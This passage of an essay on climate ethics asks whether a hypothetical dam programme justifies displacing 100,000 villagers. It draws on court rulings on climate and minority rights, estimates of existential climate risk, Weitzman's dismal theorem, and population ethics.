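In 2021 the German constitutional court applied proportionality to climate policy in a case usually named after one complainant, the activist Luisa Neubauer. The complainants, who included children and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal, challenged a 2019 law that required Germany to cut its emissions to 55 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030 but did not specify clearly enough what cuts would follow.

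In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, the Bundesverfassungsgericht rejected most of the complaints. It accepted that the state must protect life and health against climate change but did not find that parliament had failed in this duty, since Germany had joined the Paris Agreement and passed climate laws, and could also protect its people by adapting to warming.

The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal gained nothing from this part of the ruling, although people in poor and exposed countries have the strongest claims on Caney's account. The judges left open whether the constitution obliges Germany to protect them. Even if it did, they said, Germany cannot build dykes or restore forests in other countries, so nobody could tell from its emission cuts alone whether it had done enough.

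The German complainants won because the law threatened their future freedom. The judges reasoned that limiting warming to well below 2°C, and preferably 1.5°C, leaves a fixed budget of carbon dioxide, so every tonne emitted now leaves less for later. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, directly or indirectly, and when the budget runs out, the constitution will require the state to forbid most activities that do, even if people have no clean way of doing them. By allowing high emissions until 2030, parliament was therefore already restricting people's freedom after 2030, and it had to justify this immediately.

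The German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life. The German judges said that this duty "does not take absolute precedence over other interests", but that it carries more weight against them as climate change worsens. They acknowledged that even severe losses of freedom may one day be proportionate, so they said the present generation may not use up most of the carbon budget and leave the next one to make what the complainants called an "emergency stop". Mittiga sees the shortage of time as a possible reason to suspend rights and bypass democratic procedures, whereas the judges saw it as a reason to act early, while people can still keep most of their freedom.

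The judges also ruled that parliament must set the permitted emissions through legislation rather than simply approve limits set by the government, because a matter of this importance needs the public debate that legislation brings. They rejected the excuse that other countries emit greenhouse gases too. Parliament had until the end of 2022 to comply, but within months it amended the law to require a 65 per cent cut in emissions by 2030 and climate neutrality by 2045.

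The ruling offers the villagers less security than a side constraint would. If the climate's weight in the balance grows every decade, an eviction that a German court would forbid today might be lawful in 2050. The judges also dealt mainly with how to share the burden between generations and said much less about how to share it among people alive at the same time. The second question matters most to a village that has to make way for other people's electricity, and Shue's rule does address it.

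### Norway: the wind farms on Fosen

A Norwegian case that ended in October 2021 is much closer to the dam programme. The state had licensed two wind farms, Storheia and Roan, on the Fosen peninsula. Together they have 151 turbines and are part of what was reportedly the largest onshore wind project in Europe. Two groups of Sami herders, who graze their reindeer there in late winter, argued that the wind farms breached Article 27 of the Covenant, under which states may not deny members of a minority the right to enjoy their own culture with other members of their group.

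An appeal court found that the turbines threatened the existence of reindeer herding on Fosen, but it thought money could solve the problem. It awarded each herding group about 44.6 million kroner, largely to feed the animals in winter. The Supreme Court of Norway disagreed in *HR-2021-1975-S* (2021) and held the licences invalid. The feeding plan would have kept half the herd in a fairly small enclosure for about 90 days every winter. Nobody had tried this in Norway, and the judges doubted that it was compatible with the herders' culture. They counted it in the state's favour that the authorities had consulted the herders closely and changed parts of the project at their request, but they did not think consultation could excuse so serious an effect.

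The state and the wind company wanted the court to consider the benefits of renewable energy. The judges accepted that these were crucial but refused to weigh them against the herders' rights. They said courts may not balance a minority's culture against the interests of society under Article 27, because the protection would be worthless if the majority could limit it whenever it had a legitimate need. A court applying the German approach would have weighed the benefits of clean energy, but the Norwegian court would do so only if clean energy amounted to a right.

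The judges said that if Article 27 conflicts with another basic right, courts must balance the two, and that the right to a good and healthy environment might be such a right. If Caney is right, we should expect such conflicts. But the judges found none on Fosen. The energy authorities had considered several wind projects in the region in 2009, and a key reason for choosing these was that their planning was well advanced. As far as the court could tell, Norway could have produced its clean power at sites that did less harm to the herders.

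The wind farms were unlawful because they damaged reindeer herding. Because there were alternative sites, the licences also lost the one argument that might still have saved them. The court did not say how it would decide if there were no other site. Nor did it say how much clean energy a project must provide before its supporters can invoke the right to a healthy environment, even though a single wind farm, like a single dam, makes a very small difference to anyone's climate.

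Article 27 can also support claims for climate protection. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee found that Australia had breached it by failing to act in time to protect the Torres Strait Islanders, an Indigenous people living on low islands north of Queensland, from the effects of warming. Like the Sami herders, who were challenging a climate measure, the Islanders were defending a culture that depends on a particular place.

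The Norwegian court declared the licences invalid but did not order the wind farms taken down, and they kept producing power. In March 2023, after protesters blocked the entrances to several ministries in Oslo, the government apologised to the herders. The parties then turned to mediation, and according to the Norwegian government's *Agreement between Sør-Fosen Sijte and Fosen Vind*, the Storheia herders settled that December. The company promised them substantial money, and the ministry dropped its plans to reverse the licence.

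The Roan herders settled in March 2024 (Ministry of Energy, *Agreement between Nord-Fosen siida and Roan Vind*, 2024). They agreed to let the turbines run until the licence expires, and they can veto any extension. In return they receive money, and the state is to find them extra winter pasture outside their district. It hoped to have the pasture ready for the winter of 2026–27. The ministry says that both sides consider the herders' rights under Article 27 secure.

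The herders' consent has some value because the project had lacked it. But they had to bargain over land where the turbines already stood, because the state had let the companies start building before the courts had settled the case. A government that expects to lose in court can gain a lot by building first. The villagers would be in a worse position than the herders, because they could not get a flooded valley back, whereas turbines can be removed when a licence expires.

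### The Inter-American Court: a ban on irreversible harm

Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what human-rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. The court's answer, *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), goes further than the national courts did. The judges recognised a human right to a healthy climate, which protects both each person and the shared interest of present and future generations. They also called the damage to ecosystems a risk of "an existential nature" and drew a legal conclusion from that risk. By "existential" they meant a threat to the conditions in which people and other species can live healthy lives, which is broader than human extinction.

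The judges concluded that international law contains a peremptory ban on causing massive and irreversible damage to the environment, and that all states must cooperate to end conduct that breaches it. Peremptory norms are the few rules of international law, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and torture, that no treaty can override. The judges argued that people can enjoy the rights these norms protect only on a habitable planet, and that a legal system with an absolute ban on torture but none on making the planet uninhabitable would undermine its own most important rules.

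The inference is open to doubt because something people need in order to enjoy an absolute right does not have to be absolute itself. Nobody can count on freedom from torture without working courts, but a government does not break a peremptory norm by cutting their budget. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a norm becomes peremptory when the international community of states as a whole accepts it as one, but the seven judges argued mainly from general principles, and three of them wrote partial dissents.

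The government could not justify the evictions by arguing that the ban, as a peremptory norm, outranks the villagers' ordinary rights. The ban forbids states to cause certain damage, and a state can obey it without building dams in this valley or any other. The opinion also repeatedly limits what governments may do for the climate. Their measures must not make vulnerable people more vulnerable, and they must share the costs without placing disproportionate burdens on present or future generations. They must let citizens take part in decisions, consult Indigenous and tribal peoples beforehand where appropriate, and protect environmental campaigners from attacks and from prosecutions meant to silence them. Mittiga would permit censorship on some subjects, including climate disinformation. The Inter-American judges also want states to counter such disinformation, but only in ways compatible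 with freedom of expression.

The opinion requires governments to meet the tests of necessity and proportionality if they weaken their climate policies in ways that harm human rights. So a state that abandoned the dams and went on burning coal would also have to justify that choice. The judges expect governments to respect people's rights while protecting the climate, but they do not say what a government should do if it can't do both.

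### The International Court of Justice

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave its own advisory opinion on climate change. Law students from Pacific island states had started the campaign for it, Vanuatu took it up, and the General Assembly put the questions to the court. According to the text the United Nations circulated, the judges were unanimous on every point of the conclusion. They found that states have binding duties to protect the climate under the climate treaties, human-rights law, and customary law, which binds every state whether or not it has signed a treaty.

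The court agreed with much of Caney's argument about human rights. It found that drought, rising seas and natural disasters can impair people's rights to life, health, food, water and housing, so states that have promised to secure these rights must act to protect the climate. The judges added that states must do so "with due account given to the protection of human rights". States have to consider their human-rights obligations when they carry out climate treaties and their climate obligations when they carry out human-rights treaties, and the court did not rank one set above the other.

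The court's opinion also did not settle the question that the Norwegian judges had left open. It described a clean, healthy and sustainable environment as a human right that is essential for enjoying others, which may encourage judges in a case like Fosen to weigh that right against a minority's culture. However, Olowa, a legal scholar at the University of Pretoria, points out that the court refrained from explicitly recognising it as a distinct norm of customary law. The right is also missing from the court's formal conclusions. The dams' defenders could cite the opinion to argue that clean energy serves a human right, but it contains no rule for deciding between that right and the villagers' rights.

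One objection to Caney is that no single emitter deprives anyone of life or food, because warming results from billions of small acts. The court answered a legal version of this objection by saying that science can establish each state's total contribution to global emissions, and that an injured state can hold any one offender responsible without pursuing the others. A state is responsible if it fails to do what it could to prevent significant harm, which can include subsidising fossil fuels or granting licences to explore for them. To obtain compensation, though, a victim still has to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between a state's breach and the damage. The court thought this difficult but possible, and left it to be decided case by case.

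At the end of the opinion, the judges wrote that the questions concerned "an existential problem of planetary proportions that imperils all forms of life". Inside Climate News' *U.N. General Assembly Embraces Court Opinion* quotes the phrase as a warning that matches those of leading scientists. The judges did not define "existential", and none of the obligations they found depends on the word. In the same paragraph, they wrote that international law has an important but limited role in solving the problem. The Inter-American judges derived a new prohibition from existential risk, whereas the International Court relied on duties that states already had, and the last pages of its opinion give no authority for suspending rights.

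On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the opinion, prepared by Vanuatu and several other countries, by 141 votes to 8 with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against it (allAfrica, 2026). The United States had reportedly pressed other governments to oppose the resolution and to demand that Vanuatu withdraw it. The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026) says that pressure from major emitters weakened the resolution. After the vote António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that those least responsible for climate change were suffering the most from it, according to UN Geneva's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026).

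The resolution calls the opinion "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law", according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). The opinion does not bind states, but national judges have begun to use it. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that a court cited it in finding that the Dutch government was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. Islanders can bring a claim like this without proving any risk of human extinction, because they need only show that the government owes them protection and has not provided it.

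## How likely an existential climate outcome is, and how much one policy changes it

Islanders can win a climate case without proving any risk of extinction, but the dam programme's defenders claim it would cut that risk by one in a million. That figure depends on estimates of the total risk of extinction from climate change and of the share of it that avoiding 250 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would remove. Two well-known estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of about 50.

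### How much warming to expect

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world will pass 1.5°C of warming whatever governments now do. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the lowest path still possible peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century. That path requires cutting emissions by 45 per cent by 2035, while governments have pledged cuts of 11 to 15 per cent. UNEP expects 2.8°C by 2100 under present policies, or 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Skeptical Science's *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (2025) compares six research groups, whose central estimates ran from 2.4 to 2.9°C.

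Each of these figures is the middle of a range, and any risk of extinction lies at the top of that range. The width of the range depends partly on uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2021 the UN climate panel narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. According to the review article *Extinction of the human species* (2025), this change made catastrophe look less likely, but thawing permafrost and tipping points could still produce unpleasant surprises.

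A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing on its own. UNEP warns in a summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), that every extra fraction of a degree above 1.5°C makes irreversible change more likely in ice sheets, permafrost, ocean currents and coral reefs. In October 2025 an international team led by the University of Exeter reported that warm-water reefs were already passing their tipping point.

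Researchers disagree about how close the Atlantic circulation, which carries warm water north towards Europe, is to shutting down. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions and found that the current weakened but never stopped, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept driving it. Later that year Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues looked at the smaller set of simulations that continue past 2100. The deep current shut down in 70 per cent of the runs with high emissions, 37 per cent with intermediate emissions and 25 per cent with low emissions. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the shutdowns came after 2100.

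A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation would cool and dry the lands around the North Atlantic and probably weaken the monsoons of India and West Africa (Halstead 2022, *Climate change and longtermism*). Huge numbers of people could go hungry, but billions would survive.

### Two estimates of the total risk

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about one in a thousand over the next century. He counts irrevocable collapse as well as extinction, so his figure for extinction alone would be lower. He explained his estimate in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice*. He had hoped to rule out runaway warming, in which the oceans evaporate. The best paper he found concluded that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause it, but he couldn't fully exclude a milder version that would add about 40°C. Scientists expect any large release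 of carbon from permafrost or methane-bearing ice under the sea to take centuries, but he could find no firm upper limit.

Still, Ord knew of no effect that could plausibly kill everyone. In the models he examined, large areas stayed habitable even at 20°C of warming. His one-in-a-thousand estimate comes mainly from distrust of the models. Nobody thought of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun, until people had worried for decades that nuclear weapons might end humanity. Ord thinks such a large, fast change in the climate might also have a lethal effect that nobody has discovered.

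This is a good reason for caution but a weak basis for a probability estimate, because it could support one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that such estimates may remain uncertain by orders of magnitude even after much more research.

While researching for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, John Halstead built several models of the direct existential risk from climate change and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 over all time. Runaway warming would require at least 3,000 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide, about seven times the 2022 level, and Halstead thinks there is too little recoverable fossil fuel to reach that. The planet has also been more than 17°C hotter several times without all life dying out.

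Halstead estimated indirect risk separately. On the most plausible route, failed harvests cause civil wars, which draw in neighbouring states and finally the major powers. Halstead's best guess for this is also about 1 in 100,000, and the highest figure the model supports is roughly 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's best guess. Halstead warns that such models can give false precision because researchers have written almost nothing on many of the steps.

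One reader found that Halstead's figure for the carbon in permafrost, about 1 trillion tonnes, covered only the top three metres of soil. The paper Halstead cited suggests a total of 1.7 to 2 trillion. Halstead also expected climate policy to strengthen, but projected warming under current policies has barely changed, from 2.7°C in Halstead's central projection to 2.8°C in UNEP's current one.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judges the risk lower than he did in 2020 but gives no new number. The highest emissions path no longer looks likely, and the narrower range for climate sensitivity makes extreme warming less probable. A commenter on the forum version points out that the UN panel now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than it did in 2014, which may offset some of this reduction in risk.

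### Indirect routes to catastrophe

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Climate Endgame* that researchers have neglected the worst cases, partly because climate scientists dislike sounding alarmist and partly because the Paris targets drew attention to 1.5 and 2°C. They worry less about heat killing everyone than about food shortages, wars, epidemics and financial crises together bringing down states that could have survived any one of them. Warming could also leave people less able to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

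Their evidence includes a projection that, if emissions and population growth stay fairly high, about 2 billion people could be living by 2070 in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. Only 30 million people live in such places today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. In the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of the crop rises from 7 per cent at 2°C of warming to 86 per cent at 4°C.

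*Climate Endgame* defines global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population, along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. Today that would mean 2 billion deaths and 6 billion survivors. The paper gives no probability for this or for extinction, and calls for research, including a special report from the UN climate panel. Even much more extreme forecasts fall short of extinction. The forum exchange *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* cites a 2023 estimate that 8 to 12°C of warming would starve about 6 billion people by 2100. One participant thinks this is far too high because it assumes that farmers never cultivate new land.

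Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, replied that scientists already study extreme scenarios too much. *Climate Endgame* uses an emissions path they consider implausible, in which the world still runs largely on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. On a more realistic path, the UN panel expects 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. They cite projections that this would cost 2 to 15 per cent of global output, while income per person would still more than double in most countries. They also warn that apocalyptic forecasts have helped to justify coercion. Fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, for example, contributed to China's one-child policy and up to 100 million forced abortions.

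But average income is a poor guide to catastrophe, because it can double while a famine kills millions of people who earned little. The historical warning is stronger, but it concerns how governments use a forecast, not whether the forecast is true.

Kemp and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that moderate emissions could still cause extreme warming if the climate is more sensitive than expected, and that moderate warming could still cause catastrophe if societies are fragile. They list five layers of risk: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. They calculate that if each layer has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the overall chance of catastrophe is still 5 per cent.

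The arithmetic is right (0.99 to the fifth power is about 0.95), but it treats a failure in any single layer as enough. *Climate Endgame* mostly describes chains in which several things go wrong together. If all five layers had to fail, and did so independently, the chance would be one in ten billion. The layers are not independent, as Kemp and colleagues say, so the true probability is somewhere between one in ten billion and about 5%, and the calculation can't show where.

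McLaughlin argues that the shortage of research on high temperatures should make everyone wary of confident dismissals. MacAskill wrote that temperate regions would come through 7 to 10°C of warming "relatively unscathed". Torres collected testimony from climate and environmental scientists who think such claims are seriously misguided. A reader commenting on Torres (2022), *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*, objects that MacAskill based his claims about farming on the temperatures that kill crops, about 45°C, although maize and rice yield almost nothing if it is much above 30°C when they flower.

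These objections make MacAskill's picture of a very hot world hard to believe. They do not show that extinction is likely, and McLaughlin explicitly does not assume that it is. Torres had also written in Current Affairs that runaway warming was unlikely, though not impossible.

### How much the dams would change

The whole dam programme would offset 250 million tonnes of emissions, about a day and a half of the world's 2025 total, which was equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. UNEP estimates that five years of emissions at the current rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. On that basis, the dams would prevent roughly a ten-thousandth of a degree of warming.

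Suppose that Ord's one-in-a-thousand estimate is entirely a risk of extinction, that the risk is proportional to future emissions, and that the world will emit another 2,000 billion tonnes. The dams would then avoid one 8,000th of those emissions and cut the risk of extinction by one in eight million.

The figure of 2,000 billion tonnes is probably too low. Warming is now about 1.4°C, so reaching UNEP's 2.8°C would take another 70 years at the current rate of emissions. Emissions over that period would total about 4,000 billion tonnes, which halves the dams' share. The table compares these results with the programme's claim. Its last row is the sum of Halstead's figures for direct and indirect risk, 1 in 50,000.

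| Total risk | Future emissions | Cut in risk from the dams | Expected lives saved, people now alive | Expected lives saved, 10 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defenders' claim | not stated | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 10 million |
| Ord, 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 billion tonnes | 1 in 8 million | 1,000 | 1.25 million |
| Ord, 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 billion tonnes | 1 in 16 million | 500 | 625,000 |
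| Halstead, 1 in 50,000 | 2,000 billion tonnes | 1 in 400 million | 20 | 25,000 |

The dams would reduce extinction risk by one in a million only if climate change carried a 0.8 per cent chance of extinction, even on the lower emissions total. That is eight times Ord's figure. The rule of ten lives per person displaced requires the dams to save a million expected lives. If 10 trillion future people are counted, the dams meet that requirement under Ord's estimate on the lower emissions total but not on the higher one. Under Halstead's estimate, they fall short by a factor of 40.

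Proportional scaling may be wrong. Severe outcomes probably become much more likely as warming rises, so the last tonnes emitted may be more dangerous than the average tonne. If the risk rose with the cube of future emissions, the last tonnes would each add three times the average risk, and the dams would cut the total risk by one in 2.7 million. For the dams to cut it by one in a million, the risk would have to rise with the eighth power of emissions.

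The dams have only a tiny chance of making the difference in whether the world crosses a tipping point. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere along the path, that chance is proportional to the tonnes of emissions the dams avoid.

Other errors in the estimate would make the reduction in risk smaller. The coal that the dams replace may be burned in another country, or by the same country a decade later, and reservoirs give off methane as flooded plants rot. Most of Ord's figure also covers unknown mechanisms, and nobody can say how cutting a day and a half of emissions would affect them. If Kemp and colleagues are right that the main danger comes from the fragility of societies, forcing 100,000 people off their land might even increase it.

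### Deaths short of extinction

The ordinary deaths that warming causes give the dams' defenders a better argument. Bressler (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Carbon*, estimated that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. At that rate the programme would prevent about 56,000 deaths, more than 50 times the number of living people it saves by reducing extinction risk, on Ord's estimate. These deaths would happen separately, in thousands of heatwaves over many decades, so Curran's objection to adding up tiny chances of surviving one all-or-nothing disaster doesn't apply to them.

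The rate is very uncertain. Bressler's range runs from 1 death per 1,500 tonnes to a net saving of lives, which is possible because warmer winters kill fewer people. For the dams, that means anything from about 170,000 deaths prevented to 43,000 caused. The central figure also assumes 4.1°C of warming by 2100, well above current projections, and an extra tonne does less harm in a cooler world. But Bressler counted only deaths from heat and cold up to 2100, so including later deaths and those from floods, hunger, disease and war would raise the total.

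Later work hasn't settled the matter. In 2022 Tamma Carleton and colleagues found that rising incomes and adaptation, such as air conditioning, would prevent most of the extra deaths that a simple projection of today's death rates implies. In 2023 Richard Parncutt and Joshua Pearce proposed one death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At that rate, the dams would save 68,000 lives. Parncutt and Pearce got the ratio by dividing a trillion tonnes of carbon by a rough guess of a billion deaths at 2°C of warming, so its closeness to Bressler's figure doesn't confirm that figure.

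In 2025 Nerilie Abram and colleagues estimated that the 876 million tonnes of emissions from the Scarborough gas field off Western Australia would warm the planet by 0.00039°C and cause 484 extra heat deaths in Europe by 2100. At the same rate per tonne, the dams would prevent about 140 heat deaths in Europe. Most heat deaths will occur in hotter and poorer regions, so the worldwide figure would be much larger.

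Closing coal plants also saves lives sooner and nearer the plants, by reducing air pollution. A 2007 study in *The Lancet* estimated that air pollution from coal power in Europe killed about 25 people for each terawatt-hour of electricity. The dams would replace about 250 terawatt-hours of coal power, which suggests they would save about 6,000 more lives.

Even with these added, the programme would save well under one life for each person displaced. To meet the rule of ten, it would have to prevent one death for every 250 tonnes, about 18 times Bressler's rate. A government could adopt a less strict rule, since losing a home is less bad than dying. Even under that rule, wind farms that avoided the same emissions would save the same 62,000 people without displacing the villagers.

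### Weitzman's argument about worst cases

A defender might reply that averages are the wrong guide, and that the worst possibilities should decide. The economist Martin Weitzman gave this thought a mathematical form in 2009, in a result he called the "dismal theorem":

1. Limited evidence leaves the odds of extreme warming with a "fat tail", meaning that they fall slowly as the warming gets worse.
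2. The poorer people are, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them, and in a standard economic formula this worth grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
3. If the worth rises faster than the odds fall, the expected value of an extra unit in the future is infinite.
4. So people today should give up almost anything to guarantee their descendants that one extra unit.

If each step up in severity is half as likely as the last but three times as bad, each step adds one and a half times as much to the expected loss as the last, and the total grows without limit. If each step were instead a tenth as likely, the additions would shrink and the total would level off at a modest figure. The expected loss therefore depends on outcomes so extreme that nobody has data about them.

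Weitzman thought analysts had to put some ceiling on the loss, such as a value for the survival of humanity, rather than conclude that societies should spend everything they have. He found that the results then depended heavily on the ceiling they chose, and he objected that ordinary cost-benefit analyses of climate policy hid this choice.

William Nordhaus, whose climate models Weitzman was criticising, replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special assumptions about risk and poverty. He objected that it would oblige societies to spend unlimited sums on reducing other tiny risks, such as an asteroid strike. Robert Pindyck showed that if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one.

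John Horowitz and Andreas Lange made the objection that matters most for the dams. The theorem is about the value of a guaranteed transfer to the future, but a policy that slightly changes the odds guarantees nothing. Its value may be finite and small even when the total expected loss is infinite. If its value were infinite, so would be the value of building wind farms or switching off a light bulb, and the calculation would give the government no reason to choose the dams over them. Many philosophers also reject letting a remote chance of infinite loss outweigh everything else, which is a form of fanaticism.

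Weitzman's work supports the more modest conclusion that climate policy is like insurance, and Kemp and colleagues adopt it in their reply to Burgess. People sensibly insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and the risk of climate catastrophe is likewise a good reason to cut emissions faster than the average forecast would justify. But householders buy insurance to protect their own homes, whereas the villagers would give up theirs for protection that goes almost entirely to other people.

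## Whether future people's interests can outweigh present claims

Many of the people whom the dams would save from heat and cold have not been born yet. Almost all of the 10 million expected lives claimed by the programme's defenders, however, are lives that would never begin if humanity died out. A government weighing the future against the villagers therefore has to decide whether people who will exist have claims on people alive today, and whether it is bad if people who could have existed never do. Ordinary climate harm raises only the first question, since heat and hunger harm people who exist, but extinction raises both. Someone can take future people's claims very seriously without thinking it bad that possible people never exist.

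### People who will exist

Parfit argued that distance in time doesn't cancel a duty, using an example like this one: leaving broken glass in a wood is wrong even if the child who steps on it is born a century later. Herrler (2022), in *Human rights and climate risks for future generations*, makes a similar case for human rights. Herrler assumes that people with rights will live on Earth in the future, that what people do now can affect whether they enjoy those rights, and that this is especially true of needs that are unlikely to change, such as food, clean water and a safe home. Herrler concludes that people today already have duties to protect those rights. Nearly every duty applies in advance, because an action comes before its effects.

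Herrler also suggests that date of birth can be a ground for discrimination, like sex or race. People who benefit from cheap coal power and people who live with the resulting heat belong to different generations, and the later generations have no vote. If Herrler is right, a government must justify putting them at a disadvantage. But equal treatment does not give people born in 2100 priority over villagers alive today.

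Parfit also identified the main difficulty with such claims, which he called the non-identity problem. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if the parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Parfit asked how many people could truthfully say they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

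Suppose a government chooses coal over wind power for the next century because coal is cheaper. In 2200 a woman named Ana is born on a low-lying coast. Floods ruin her home and she dies at 45, though she is glad to have lived. If the government had chosen wind, her ancestors would have led different lives and she would never have existed. Someone else would have lived to 80 on a safer coast. The coal policy is therefore not worse for Ana, or for anyone else alive in 2200 who owes their existence to it. If a policy is wrong only when it makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, the government has not wronged any of them.

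Parfit, like most people, could not accept that. He thought it made no moral difference whether the people who suffer would have existed anyway. The problem is also smaller for harm in this century. A child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100, and no later policy can change who that child is. The villagers, too, exist whether or not the government builds the dams.

One reply is that a person can be wronged without being made worse off. In 1986 the philosopher James Woodward gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but it still wrongs him. A government could likewise wrong Ana by causing floods that breach her right to a safe home, even though she would not exist without its policy. For Herrler, people have human rights regardless of their identity, so the government can have duties to the people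 who will live on the coast without knowing who they will be.

One objection to this reply is that Ana may be glad the government chose coal, and Parfit suggested that people in her position might waive their rights. But being glad to be alive is not the same as consenting to the flood, and a government can hardly rely on permission that nobody can give for two centuries. A harder objection is that the government could not have respected Ana's right, because any policy that spared her the flood would have meant she was never born. A defender can say that the duty was to avoid endangering whoever came to live there, but then it is less clear that the government owed the duty to Ana.

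Rights also set a minimum. If everyone in 2200 were poor but had enough food, water and shelter, the choice of coal would have violated nobody's rights, even if wind would have led to a population twice as well off. Many people would still think the government had chosen badly.

In *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* (2013), the Oxford philosopher John Broome, who helped write the UN climate panel's fifth assessment, separates duties of justice, which we owe to particular people, from duties to promote goodness, which we owe to nobody in particular. A government can therefore have reason to make the world of 2200 better without owing this to any particular person. Bou-Habib, in *Climate Matters for Future People*, objects that Broome gives future people too little protection, because he treats the effects of climate policy on them as irrelevant to justice and relies on weaker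 duties of goodness. Broome answered in 2016 that climate ethics doesn't need the idea of an improvement for particular people. He also thinks the idea is defective because it can produce circular rankings of policies, according to Broome's *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*.

If Broome is right, the villagers have a claim of justice against the dams, but people in the far future have no claim of justice in favour of the dams. The villagers' claim could still be outweighed, because Broome also thinks that goodness counts for relatively more in public decisions than in private ones.

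### Three views of extinction

If humanity goes extinct before 2200, nobody will be alive that year to be wronged. Whether extinction is bad beyond the deaths it causes depends on how we value population size, and the main views give very different answers. The table uses the defenders' claim that the dams cut extinction risk by one in a million.

| View | Why extinction is bad | The dam programme |
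|---|---|---|
| Total view: more well-being in total is better | It kills everyone alive and prevents all later good lives | Saves 10 million expected lives, 100 for each person evicted |
| Average view: higher average well-being is better | It lowers the average, if later lives would have gone better than earlier ones | Depends on how good later lives would be |
| Person-affecting view: an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist | It kills people and makes them suffer | Saves 8,000 expected lives, one for every 12 or 13 people evicted |

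In a 1992 passage reproduced in Stafforini's collection of quotations, Broome wrote that the total and average views differ most over extinction. The loss would be inconceivably large on the total view, but it might hardly matter on some versions of the average view.

Suppose that lives up to now have been worth 50 points on average and that later lives would be worth 100. If 10 trillion more people live, the average over all of history will be near 100, whereas extinction would leave it near 50. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk then raises the expected average by about 50 millionths of a point. If each of the 100,000 villagers loses 20 points, the evictions lower the average by only a fifth of a millionth of a point, because the loss is spread over 10 trillion people, so this view easily justifies the dams. But if later lives would be worth only 30 points, humanity's survival would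 lower the average, and the same view would count the reduced risk as a loss. In both cases, the villagers' losses barely affect the result.

Each view has an implication that many people find hard to accept. The total view leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On this view, a population of 1.1 trillion people with lives worth 1 point each is better than 10 billion people with lives worth 100 points each, because its total is higher (1.1 trillion points against 1 trillion), even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, describe such lives as having just enough ecstasy to outweigh the agony, or as a diet of potatoes and Muzak. Several philosophers accept the conclusion and think our reaction to it is unreliable. A minister who accepted it might have to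 prefer an overcrowded, overheated planet to a pleasant one with fewer people.

The average view avoids that result but implies what Arrhenius called the sadistic conclusion. In a population of a million people with lives worth 100 points each, adding one person whose life is worth minus 100 lowers the average by about 0.0002 points. Adding a thousand people with good lives worth 50 points each lowers it by about 0.05. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the person who suffers terribly.

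Defenders of the person-affecting view have difficulty explaining an asymmetry between creating happy people and creating miserable ones. Most people think a couple has a strong reason not to conceive a child who would live only a few years, in constant pain. Many also think a couple who could have a happy child do nothing wrong by remaining childless. If being born cannot make a happy child better off, it is hard to see how it could make a suffering child worse off, and the view then gives the couple no reason to avoid conceiving the suffering child. If being born can make a suffering child worse off, defenders of the view need to explain why it cannot make a happy child better off.

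A long human future will almost certainly contain some miserable lives. If we accept the asymmetry, those lives count against that future and the happy lives count for nothing. Extinction would then be an improvement, apart from the deaths, and reducing its probability would count against the dams. The asymmetry is also less widely shared than philosophers often assume. Arrhenius and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Spears in which only a minority of respondents endorsed it.

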